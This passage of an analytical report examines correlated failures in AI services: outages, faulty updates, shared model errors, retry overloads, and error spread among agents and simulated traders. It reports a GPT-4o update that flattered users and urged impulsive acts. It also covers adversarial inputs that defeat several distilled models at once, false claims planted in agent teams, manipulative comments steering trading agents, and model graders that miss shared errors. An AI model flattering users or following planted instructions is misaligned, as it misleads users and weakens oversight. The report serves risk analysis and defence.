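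Many of the customers most affected were security teams. Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier that month, and many companies with access were using it to look for vulnerabilities and test their defences. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes their frustration at losing access. Two days after the order, more than a hundred technology and security executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the Commerce Secretary and the National Cyber Director in a letter to lift the ban. Customers can do little else when a ban causes the outage, because Anthropic's engineers can't fix it.

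The June withdrawal also lasted about 150 times as long as Claude's outage in September. Neither spare servers nor another reseller could help, so customers needed a different model that they could use for weeks. Opus 4.8 was probably good enough for ordinary work. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were also new, so few companies are likely to have built much on them. An order against a model that many companies relied on heavily would have done far more damage.

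The US Department of War's switch away from Anthropic's models gives some idea of how long a large customer can take to change providers. The department's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude began months before the June order. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and in early March the department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. By mid-June the department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models, according to its statement in Fortune (2026). It added that it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider". The department may therefore still have had up to a third of its AI workflows left to move more than three months after the president's order.

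The longer a model is unavailable, the more time there also is for its substitute to fail. In early 2026, Ookla recorded two disruption days for ChatGPT in a 90-day period. At that rate, a customer who relied on ChatGPT as a substitute for 19 days would have had about a 35% chance of at least one disruption day. The grid's 30-minute rule keeps the period of exposure to a second failure short, but Anthropic's customers could not shorten theirs, because its length depended on negotiations between the company and the government.

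The withdrawal was a common-mode failure because everything built on the two models lost them on the same evening, whatever servers it used. There is no sign that it set off a cascade, and Bloomberg Government's account describes lost abilities, not overloaded substitutes. But the order could have been broader. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all releases of new frontier models. If the Commerce Department had also restricted GPT-5.5, a customer with contracts at both Anthropic and OpenAI could have lost its first choice and its backup in one evening, because both companies answer to the same government.

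## Do applications and rival models share the same faults?

A model can stay online and still give bad answers to everyone who uses it. Its servers respond on time, so status pages look normal and failover never starts. Sometimes the cause is a change one company made to its model or the software around it. Several companies' models share other weaknesses, so a customer can't escape those just by changing provider.

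### When an update changes the model

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT with one that turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to several training changes that had each looked harmless alone. One rewarded the model for the kind of answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer to hear that they are right. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

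OpenAI missed the problem in testing for a related reason. Before the launch, the company gave the update to a small number of users and looked at measures such as their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that had helped cause the fault. A model that flatters people is likely to do well on such a test. Some expert testers felt the model was "slightly off", but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because the users liked the update.

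By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night, which reduced the harm, and began restoring the old version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable, so some users had the faulty model for four or five days. OpenAI's account covers only ChatGPT, so the incident is a better example of one change reaching a huge number of people than of one change breaking many companies' products.

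The three bugs that degraded Claude in August and September 2025 reached API customers, but very unevenly. One bug sent some Claude Sonnet 4 calls to servers set up for much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8% of calls, but a routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the share, which peaked at 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. On Amazon's Bedrock the share peaked at 0.18%, and on Google's Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%. The other two bugs, one of which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, affected neither platform.

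Because the bugs weren't in the model's weights, switching to a reseller would have avoided nearly all of the problem, but the problem was hard to detect. Anthropic's tests didn't pick up the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The routing also tended to send a user's later messages to the same server as the first, so some people got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

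In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, complained again. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three causes, none of them in the model's weights:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's record of its own reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive.
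- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short. One evaluation later showed that this lowered performance by 3%.

Anthropic had reversed all three changes by 20 April. The changes also affected Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, but not the API, so a company that called the same Claude models directly would not have been affected.

The March bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause. According to InfoQ (2026), staff had been using different builds of the tool from customers. Stella Laurenzo detected the decline in an independent audit of 6,852 session files, which found that Claude had moved from studying code before changing it towards editing it straight away. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in the audit, but customers who keep such records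 can evidently notice a change that a provider's own tests miss.

### Do rival models make the same mistakes?

Using another company's model would have been a good way to avoid all of these faults, since none of them came from anything the companies share. It helps less with correlated errors, which are mistakes that different models make on the same inputs more often than they would by chance. Separate teams of programmers who write the same program independently can also make some of the same mistakes.

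Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). For each pair of models, they took the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer.

Suppose each question has four options, one of them right. When two models both miss a question, they would choose the same wrong option a third of the time if they picked randomly among the three. If they both miss 50 questions and choose the same wrong option on 30 of them, their agreement rate is 0.60, well above chance. The rate excludes questions that either model gets right because including them would hide how often the models share mistakes. Two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of all questions, even if their mistakes have nothing in common.

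| Dataset | Models | Size | What it measures | Average | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| Résumé scoring | 20 | 1,800 pairs of résumés and jobs | Correlation between errors in the scores | About 0.65 | 0 |

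Chance agreement is lower on Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options. Every pair of models there agreed more often than chance, as did 97.5% of the pairs on Helm. In one extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer 99.87% of the time when both were wrong. That suggests a common origin, although Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two.

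The résumé figure, for models of average accuracy from different companies, is harder to interpret because a model's error here is the gap between its score and a human's. If the human gave an odd score, every model appears to make the same mistake.

Kim and colleagues then estimated which factors make two models err alike. On Helm, coming from the same company raised the agreement rate by only 0.02. Accuracy had a much larger effect, with the estimated rate rising from 0.60 to about 0.74 when both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. On Hugging Face, the same difference in accuracy added 0.05, while a shared company added 0.07 and a shared architecture 0.08. A customer who buys the two best models may therefore find them especially likely to make the same mistakes.

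Some of this agreement probably has causes other than shared faults in the models. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. The answer key can also be wrong, so that two models that both answer correctly are counted as sharing an error. Questions with wrong keys make up a larger share of the apparent mistakes of very accurate models, so they could explain some of the link between accuracy and agreement.

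According to Kim and colleagues, *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. The paper used a different measure, which takes into account the probability a model gives to each option, so it can detect when two models came close to choosing the same wrong answer.

Both studies also found a problem with using one model to check another. In Kim and colleagues' test, a model grading other models' answers accepted wrong ones whenever it would have made the same mistake. It consistently overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company.

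### Evidence from forecasts and newer models

The newest models in Kim and colleagues' hiring experiments date from 2024, and those in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) are hardly newer. Spiro asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of "yes" for 568 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, after the answers were known. A model's error was its estimate minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, and leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training barely changed it.

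Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise". The correlation doesn't justify that, because everyone's error on a question includes the same outcome. Imagine two forecasters who know nothing and name unrelated random probabilities around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If half the questions resolve as yes, the outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and each forecaster's probabilities have a variance of 0.04. The correlation between their errors is

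0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) ≈ 0.86

which is higher than Spiro's figure, even though these forecasters share no bias at all. The same problem affects Spiro's estimate that three models are worth only about 1.3 independent ones. (The standard formula gives 1.2.)

Spiro's better evidence is that all three models overestimated the chance that the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. They may have learned this from people. Before ChatGPT's release, Metaculus users overestimated most on roughly the same topics as the models, with a correlation of 0.87, though this comparison covers only five topics.

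In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had several AI models from 2026 grade essays, conversations and chatbot replies that people had already graded. Three were inexpensive language models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A fourth, Jev, gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text, so one might expect it to make different mistakes.

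Rao and Callison-Burch took the 84 wrong answers that Jev had been most confident about, 12 from each of seven datasets. Three language models judged the same items and repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 judgements, or 96%. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, they would have repeated it in about 50%, judging by how often each model gave that answer on similar items. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated it in 95%. When the test used Perplexity's Decider, a second system of Jev's type, the three cheaper models repeated 87% of its most confident errors, against an expected 48%.

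Other models are probably more likely to share a model's confident mistakes than its other mistakes. Across all of Jev's errors on these datasets, other models shared the error 9 to 34 percentage points more often than they would if errors were independent, a smaller excess than for Jev's confident errors. Some of the errors are also debatable, since graders disagreed with each other on 62 of the 72 items that Jev got confidently wrong and that several people had graded.

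Still, the overlap limited how much combining models could help. Rao and Callison-Burch calculated what would happen if Jev handled the cases where its confidence was high and passed the rest to one of the cheaper language models. Even with the most favourable threshold, this was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single system. Taking the median of several systems' grades was not clearly better than using the best system alone.

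### Weaknesses that models share through their training

Models from different companies may make the same mistakes because they learned from the same model. Developers often train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method known as distillation. DeepSeek, for example, used its R1 model to train versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. The released training code for Perplexity's Decider uses an OpenAI model to label some of the examples.

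Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, measured whether this also gives models the same security weaknesses. They used adversarial inputs, which are inputs that someone has altered to make a model misbehave. For a group of *M* models, they estimated *k*, the smallest number of different inputs that together defeat a chosen share of the group. Their measure is

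systemic adversarial robustness = *k* / *M*

For eight models, the value ranges from 1/8 (0.125), when a single input defeats them all, to 1, when each model needs its own input. A low value means the models share weaknesses. Finding the true minimum is too hard for large models, so the researchers searched step by step for inputs that defeated as many of the remaining models as possible. The true value could therefore be lower than their estimate.

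| Group | Inputs needed originally | After training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | After further training on outputs attributed to Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models from five developers | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Five Qwen models and one Llama model | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.7 |

These are the average numbers of inputs needed to defeat every model in the group. DeepSeek-R1 had the larger effect on the eight models and Claude Opus on the six, so neither teacher was consistently worse.

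The drop is probably due in part, but not entirely, to each student becoming easier to defeat on its own. Extra training can weaken a model's safeguards whatever the source, and fewer inputs would defeat a group of weaker models. But in a separate group of ten small models, individual robustness fell by 5.3%, while the group measure for defeating 85% of them fell by 15.0%. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also used one teacher's labels to train 20 programs to recognise handwritten digits. Far fewer different inputs were then enough to defeat most of the group, although each program was about as easy to fool as before.

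The eight language models came from five developers throughout the experiment, but they became less diverse in the respect that matters to an attacker.

### Can a better algorithm leave everyone worse off?

"Algorithmic monoculture" means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, as when every company chooses a model because it is better than the alternatives. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan argued that this can make the companies worse off as a group, even if the algorithm is better for each of them in isolation.

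A made-up example shows how this can happen. Two firms each want to hire one person, and one of several hundred applicants is outstanding. Each firm's own reviewers spot her half the time, independently of the other firm's. A hiring algorithm spots her 70% of the time, but when it misses her it ranks her too low for either firm to hire her. A coin toss decides which firm chooses first. A firm's chance of hiring her is then:

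| | Other firm uses its reviewers | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its reviewers | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 52.5% | 35% |

Each firm has a better chance with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 35% chance, down from 37.5% when both used reviewers. The chance falls because the second firm now repeats the first firm's mistakes, whereas a separate reviewer might have noticed an applicant the first firm missed.

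In this example, the trap exists only if the algorithm finds her between about 67% and 75% of the time. Above 75%, both firms would gain from sharing it. Below about 67%, a firm would do better to keep its reviewers when the other used the algorithm.

However, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, who also worked on the study of correlated errors, showed in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2024) that a shared algorithm can benefit applicants on average. About as many people get jobs as before, but those the algorithm favours receive several offers and can take the one they like best.

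Kim and colleagues tested both arguments in simulated labour markets, with real résumés and job descriptions. In one simulation, every firm had the same job to fill and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If all firms use one model, they all interview the same people and 75% of applicants get no interview anywhere. If 20 firms rank people at random, the share without an interview is

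0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.003

or 0.3%. When each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants still got no interview. Five or six firms making independent random choices would exclude about as many, so the 20 firms gave applicants far fewer separate chances than their number suggests. Some of those applicants may simply have been unsuitable, since good judges would also agree about them.

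Another simulation had 60 applicants and 30 firms with one job each, so half the applicants missed out whatever method the firms used. As Peng and Garg had predicted, the people who were hired got jobs they liked better when all firms used the same model. With a shared model, someone who applied to 30 firms was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one, compared with seven times as likely when firms ranked applicants at random. However, the average for job preferences covers only the people who got jobs, so it leaves out the harm to a good applicant whom every firm turns down because the shared model misjudges them.

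The firms' results only partly support the case for diversity. Of the arrangements that used language models, giving every firm the same randomly chosen model was the worst at getting the best applicants hired. The best arrangement was for each firm to use the newest model from one of five companies. These models make more similar mistakes than a random selection does, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity. This part of the simulation relied on human ratings of only 30 applicants and 15 jobs, so the ranking of the arrangements is fairly tentative.

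### From benchmarks to real applications

A high correlation between errors doesn't mean that shared errors are common. Suppose two weak models each get 30% of questions wrong, independently of each other, and choose the same wrong answer half the time when both are wrong. They give the same wrong answer on

0.30 × 0.30 × 0.5 = 4.5%

of all questions. Now take two strong models that each get only 5% wrong, always on the same questions, and choose the same wrong answer 90% of the time. They also give the same wrong answer on 4.5% of all questions, even though their errors overlap almost completely.

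Checking the two weak models' answers against each other would expose 85% of the mistakes that either one makes, because the other usually gives a different answer. The same check would expose only 10% of the strong models' mistakes. As models improve, they can make fewer mistakes overall while a second model catches a smaller share of them.

A second provider can protect a company well against outages even if both providers' models make the same errors. If Claude stops responding and the company switches to a GPT model with the same blind spots, the answers it gets are no worse than they were the day before. Shared errors matter much more if the company uses the second model to check the first one's answers. The second model is likely to miss those errors, so it can be poor protection against bad answers.

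Benchmarks also give every model the same question in the same words, whereas real applications add their own instructions, documents and checks. These additions may remove some shared mistakes but may also leave a common weakness in place, since two applications that look different to their users can still use their models for the same task.

For many applications to fail together, they also have to receive the same kind of difficult input at about the same time. This happens easily in financial markets, because traders see the same prices and news. Elsewhere, a shared weakness can go unnoticed for months. If most models accept a new type of fake invoice, nothing happens until criminals start sending it, and then many companies could lose money in the same week.

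## Can one failure set off the next?

Unlike a shared weakness, a cascade needs something to carry trouble from a failed system to a working one. On a power grid, that is electric current. For AI services, the nearest equivalent is customers' requests, because customers who lose one model can send their requests to another.

### Where the calls go when a provider fails

Suppose providers A, B and C handle 50%, 30% and 20% of all calls, and A goes down. If every call moves to the survivors, B and C have to handle 100 units of work instead of their usual 50. In general, when a provider with share *s* fails, the others normally carry 1 − *s* and suddenly have to carry everything. The extra work is *s*, so as a fraction of their normal load they need

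spare capacity ≥ *s* / (1 − *s*)

| Provider lost | Survivors' normal load | Extra load | Spare capacity needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (50%) | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| B (30%) | 70 | 30 | 43% |
| C (20%) | 80 | 20 | 25% |

For equal providers, this is the same rule as for identical power lines.

If A, B and C each had 50% spare capacity, the remaining two could handle the full load if B or C failed, but not if A did. B and C could together handle only 75 of the 100 units that would arrive. They could stop the cascade by refusing a quarter of the calls, which is known as load shedding. If they tried to serve every call, they might fail too.

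The formula assumes that the calls spread in proportion to the survivors' size. If all of A's customers had chosen B as their backup, B would need 167% to spare. In practice, many calls wouldn't move, because a lot of applications work with only one company's API. If only a fifth of A's calls moved, B and C would each need 20% to spare.

Providers rarely publish how much spare capacity they have, but it can run out on an ordinary day. On the morning of 30 July 2026, OpenAI had too little capacity for some ChatGPT conversations for almost an hour and a half, and its account of the incident doesn't mention an outage anywhere else.

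There seems to be no documented case of one AI provider's outage overloading another. The obvious candidate is ChatGPT's failure on 3 September, but no public traffic figures support it.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

When a program gets no timely response to a request, it usually sends the request again. During an overload, thousands of programs do this at once, and their retries can keep the service overloaded after the original problem has gone. Engineers call this a metastable failure. According to *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025), such failures are rare overall but surprisingly common among the cloud outages that make the news.

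In *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, Zhang and Wang (2026) produced metastable failures in a server running a language model. They ran three open models, one at a time, on a single Nvidia H100 chip with vLLM, an open-source program for serving models. Calls arrived at 60% of the server's capacity, rose to 2.7 times capacity for 107 seconds, and then returned to 60% for 12 minutes. Each simulated customer gave up after 120 seconds and, in some runs, retried up to three times.

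All three models recovered within the 12 minutes when calls weren't retried, but when they were, none of the calls that arrived in that time got an answer. For the model that Zhang and Wang studied most closely, the server still completed work at 95% to 98% of its capacity, but nearly all of it was for customers who had already given up.

The arithmetic is simple. If calls arrive at a fraction *u* of capacity and each one leads to *a* attempts, the server faces a load of *u* × *a*. Here that was

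0.6 × 4 = 2.4

or more than twice what the server could do. With four attempts per call, an overload can sustain itself at any normal load above 25% of capacity. OpenAI's Python library, which many developers use to call models, retries twice by default, which puts the threshold at 33%. Spare capacity that looks generous on a normal day may therefore be far too small once customers start retrying.

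A surge also has to be big enough to start the loop. The one in the experiment left a backlog of

(2.7 − 1) × 107 ≈ 182 seconds

of work, longer than the 120 seconds that customers were willing to wait. A surge to 1.5 times capacity left only 54 seconds, and all three models recovered in four minutes despite the retries. At twice capacity the backlog was 107 seconds, and one of the three models failed to recover.

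The same arithmetic suggests how one provider's outage could overload another. If provider B normally runs at 60% of capacity and its load doubles when A fails, B is 20% over capacity. Its backlog then grows by 12 seconds every minute, reaching two minutes after ten minutes of overload. If B's customers behave like the ones in the experiment, B could stay overloaded even after A has recovered and taken back its own customers.

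Cancelling a computation as soon as the customer gave up helped, but it didn't restore service in any run with retries, and customers received answers to only 13% to 38% of the calls that arrived after the surge. A retry typically reached the front of the queue with less than half a second left before its own deadline, so the server would start work and abandon it, and the same call would return to the back of the queue.

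Some other remedies did work. The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the smallest of the three models.

| Measure | Did service recover? | Share of the surge's calls that got an answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 51–53% |
| Retry budget: refuse most retries once they exceed a tenth of new calls | Yes | 51–54% |
| Cap of 100 calls on the server | Yes | 41% |
| Cap of 100 calls ahead of the server, newest served first, with cancellation | Yes | 93–94%, many late |
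| Coalescing: connect each retry to the computation already running for that call | Yes | 100%, nearly half late |

A retry budget protects customers who come later but does little for those caught in the surge. Coalescing, which connects a retry to work already in progress, is better for an agent that can't finish its task without an answer. It fails if the server cancels abandoned work immediately, an otherwise sensible precaution, because the retry then has no work to connect to.

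These results come from one server with artificial traffic. Zhang and Wang note that if customers were prepared to wait ten minutes, the loop could not start until the backlog reached about ten minutes. A large provider can also move work between many servers, which the experiment did not include.

A customer's own failover system can start a smaller version of the same loop. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in services that draw on several AI providers, includes a simulation in which 100 calls switch at once to a backup that accepts 15 a minute. Even perfectly spaced calls would take almost seven minutes to get through. If all 100 programs retried every second, they would send up to 6,000 calls a minute. *FailureAtlas* recommends waiting longer after each failed attempt, varying the wait randomly so that programs don't all retry together, and adding a circuit breaker, software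 that temporarily stops calls to a failing service. Providers usually limit calls per minute separately for each customer, so the excess retries would mostly hurt the company that sent them. Rejecting those retries is a form of load shedding that protects other customers.

### OpenAI's incidents in 2026

Within a single provider, one failure can overload other parts of the system and cause them to fail too, as OpenAI described in its account of an outage on 19 July 2026. During maintenance by a cloud supplier, one regional copy of a database behind OpenAI's identity checks became unavailable. The remaining copies couldn't carry the load, so requests slowed down or failed. That made caches, which store recent results to reduce the database's load, less effective and pushed more work onto other services. Automatic failover didn't move enough traffic out of the region, and protective controls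 began rejecting requests. The disruption lasted 57 minutes, until engineers redirected traffic by hand.

The region's database therefore did not meet the N-1 criterion. OpenAI's list of improvements included an explicit check that its services can withstand the loss of one copy. OpenAI had already had a warning on 4 February, when planned maintenance on another database copy shifted traffic to the remaining ones and overloaded them. Retries between OpenAI's own services made the overload worse. OpenAI put the peak error rate at about 18% and promised more database capacity in critical regions. The two incidents may have involved different databases.

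On 23 July, a safety system worsened an OpenAI outage. A supplier's network maintenance went wrong at 7:44 a.m. Pacific time and cut off traffic in one region. Services had initially recovered by 11:16, but then the supplier's automatic defences against denial-of-service attacks (floods of traffic meant to knock a service offline) started dropping OpenAI's traffic in additional regions. Full recovery took until 2:26 p.m. (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI doesn't explain what triggered the defences, but a rush of returning traffic is a plausible cause. In Ohio in 2003, the relay on the Sammis-Star line similarly treated heavy load as a short circuit.

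Two days later, a faulty configuration disrupted logins and other functions across ChatGPT, Codex and the API. Engineers removed it, but a bug in the deployment system let an automatic process put it back about an hour and a half later. OpenAI's account (2026) describes a repeated common-mode failure more than a cascade, since the same configuration caused both disruptions.

Retries appear repeatedly in OpenAI's reports. On 3 February, they created a feedback loop that slowed recovery in one region. Delays in distributing the corrected settings also contributed, and the region took two hours longer to recover than most others. OpenAI has since planned circuit breakers. The closest match to a metastable failure came on 20 April, when a temporary fault in a system that authorises ChatGPT requests led to an overload. OpenAI found that retries, caching and routing had amplified the overload and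 kept the service from recovering gracefully. Engineers had to cut the load and move traffic before ChatGPT fully recovered, 102 minutes after the disruption began.

Not every fault went that far. On 10 February, when one group of servers ran short of capacity, OpenAI turned on load shedding and disabled some retries. On 12 February, retries increased traffic for a while, but OpenAI restored the service within 20 minutes. On 21 July, database restarts stopped people from logging in, but OpenAI reported that users already signed in could continue and that the API kept completing calls.

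Cascades caused by load are therefore a known problem inside at least one large provider. In all of these incidents, the documented failures stayed within OpenAI and its suppliers, and several did not affect the API that other companies' applications use. A cascade between providers would work the same way on a larger scale, but for now this is a plausible extrapolation.

### When one agent's output is another's input

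A failure can also spread through the content of messages between agents. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a personnel department agent that passes a new employee's details to agents that grant computer access and set up payroll. If the first agent gets the job title wrong, the others may give the employee the wrong permissions and salary, even though every server is working. Spare capacity does not help, because a faulty message gets through as quickly as a correct one.

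In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), Xie, Zhu and colleagues measured how easily such errors spread in six popular frameworks for building teams of AI agents. They planted one false but plausible claim, an outdated notice about a change of data source, in the first agent's instructions and counted how many agents repeated or relied on it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually did, even in some teams where an agent was assigned to review the others' work.

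How far an error spread depended heavily on the team's structure. Some frameworks have a central agent that assigns work to the others. In the two such frameworks that Xie and colleagues tested, an error planted in the central agent reached the whole team. When they planted it in a worker, it reached 9.7% of the team in one framework and 15.9% in the other. The central agent seldom passed on workers' errors.

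Xie and colleagues also fitted a model of the process. If *m* of the agents that send messages to a given agent already hold the error, and each persuades it with probability *β* in a round, the chance that it adopts the error in that round is

1 − (1 − *β*)^*m*

In teams where agents broadcast their messages to each other, *β* was about 0.37, so one mistaken colleague would convince an agent 37% of the time, and three would do so 75% of the time. Agents hardly ever recovered, with a fitted chance of dropping the error of at most 2.5% per round in any team structure.

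The experiment probably overstates how easily ordinary mistakes spread, because agents give their instructions more weight than a passing remark in a message. Its evidence on the timing of corrections is weaker still. Xie and colleagues report that a correction at the second step came after 1.0 contaminated rounds on average and one at the sixth step after 3.9. But a later correction almost always follows more rounds, so this doesn't show that the error became harder to remove.

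Errors can grow or shrink as they pass through a chain of agents. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) uses a measure that is above 1 when the chain makes invented facts worse and below 1 when it reduces them. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, distinguish agents that amplify an error from those that weaken or correct it. They tested six workflows on ten sets of knowledge and reasoning tasks, using three Qwen models. They used each agent's response to errors in its input to predict which conditions would do most damage to the final answer. The predicted and actual rankings had an average correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical method. A company could use such measurements to find its weakest hand-off and put a check there.

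Checking the messages that agents send each other can stop an error from spreading. Xie and colleagues built a filter that splits each message into separate claims, compares them with claims it has already confirmed, and sends contradicted ones back to the agent that wrote them. The filter kept the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. A filter like this needs a source of truth beyond the agents' agreement, because another model may well make the same mistake.

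All of this evidence comes from experiments on single teams of agents. Reid and colleagues deliberately limit their guidance to agents under one organisation's control, where someone can at least inspect the whole chain. A failure could also cascade between companies, for example if a supplier's agent sent a wrong delivery date to a factory's agent, which then changed orders with a dozen other firms. There seems to be no public record of a chain like this in real use.

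### Traders with the same false information

Agents in a financial market affect one another even if they never exchange a message, because each trade moves a price that everyone else sees. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) studied this with simulated traders run by language models.

They began by giving seven models 64 trading scenarios. For each model, they separated the trading that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value from the rest of its behaviour, the residual. If traders' residuals are independent, they mostly cancel out in a large market. If they have an average correlation *ρ* and each has variance *σ*², the variance of the average residual among *N* traders is

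(1 − *ρ*)*σ*² / *N* + *ρσ*²

The second term, *ρσ*², doesn't shrink as more traders join. In the experiment, *σ*² was 0.021 and *ρσ*² was 0.010. Going from one trader to ten would reduce the variance from 0.021 to about 0.011, but adding another thousand would barely reduce it further.

More capable models had more strongly correlated residuals, but whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. The statistical evidence is a little weaker than it looks because the analysis treats the 21 pairs of models as independent observations, even though each of the seven models appears in six pairs.

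Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in one asset for 100 rounds. Its true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after about a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after another third. In each run, traders based on a single model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite) replaced some or all of the traders who bought and sold at random.

The more AI traders there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value. With only AI traders, the average gap was about 1.3 for Gemini, 1.7 for Haiku and 2.1 for Sonnet. Acting alike helped here because the traders were all correcting the same mispricing.

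In a further experiment, every agent received eight comments each round claiming that the displayed fair value was 25% to 30% too high and telling it to trade on a lower figure. In markets with only AI traders, the average gap between price and true value rose to between five and seven times its level in a market of purely random traders. The share of trades that pushed the price in the right direction fell from 100% with neutral comments to 42% for Sonnet, 54% for Haiku and 68% for Gemini.

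The large error is not very surprising, because agents that followed the comments would pull the price well below the true value. It is more worrying that no agent pushed the price back up. A real market would have some traders with better information, and exchanges can halt trading after a sharp fall. The experiment also had only three runs of each condition.

The result is also closer to a common-mode failure than to a cascade, because all the agents read the same false comments. Ross and colleagues place their work nearest to research on shared exposure, which economists distinguish from contagion. As an example of what feedback between automated traders can do, they cite the Flash Crash of 2010, which briefly wiped out almost $1 trillion of market value. The algorithms involved in that crash were much simpler than language models, and the evidence that language models cause trouble in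 markets so far comes only from simulations.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary paper, models shared exposure and contagion together. In the model, agents built on the same foundation model face a common shock that doesn't average out, however many agents there are. Trouble can also spread from agent to agent, and beyond a certain threshold it keeps spreading. Dividing the agents into separate groups can contain this contagion but doesn't reduce the common shock.

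Nagaraj and Lee conclude that only prevention reduces the worst risk, since monitoring comes too late. This assumes that no reviewer can intercept an irreversible action in time, which might not be true of a bank that held large payments for an hour before sending them. They call their numbers illustrative and describe fitting the model to real deployments as the central open problem, so the model can't be used to estimate how likely an AI-driven financial crisis is.

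### How far would a cascade run?

Grid engineers have measured how far failures spread. Their basic tool is the branching process, which treats a cascade like a family tree. The initial failures are the first generation, the failures they cause are the second, and so on. The propagation ratio *r* is the average number of further failures that each failure causes. Starting from *n* failures, the expected total is

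*n* + *nr* + *nr*² + … = *n* / (1 − *r*)

as long as *r* is below 1. With *r* = 0.5, each initial failure leads to an average of two failures in total, including itself. With *r* = 0.9, it leads to ten. Each failure directly causes less than twice as many others as before, yet the total is five times as large. At 1 or above, the expected total has no limit except the size of the system.

The size of a cascade can differ greatly from the average. If the number of further failures each failure directly causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for counts of random events, then with *r* = 0.9 about 41% of initial failures would cause no others. The total number of failures would have a standard deviation of 30, three times the average. An operator could see many small incidents and conclude that the system is safe.

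*Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data* (Dobson, Carrington and colleagues, 2017) estimated *r* from 10,942 unplanned line outages recorded over 14 years at a large North American utility. A gap of more than an hour between outages marked the start of a new cascade, and a gap of more than a minute marked a new generation within the same cascade. The estimate of *r* was 0.28, so 100 initial outages led to about 139 in total. About 84% of cascades ended after the first generation.

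In cascades with a weather-related cause, *r* was 0.55, compared with 0.13 in the others. But a storm can bring down two lines within the same hour without the first outage causing the second, and the method still counts the second as propagation. Dobson and colleagues warn that this makes the figure for bad weather hard to interpret. Applying the method to AI services would create the same problem. If two services lost power at the same data centre ten minutes apart, a common-mode failure would look like a cascade.

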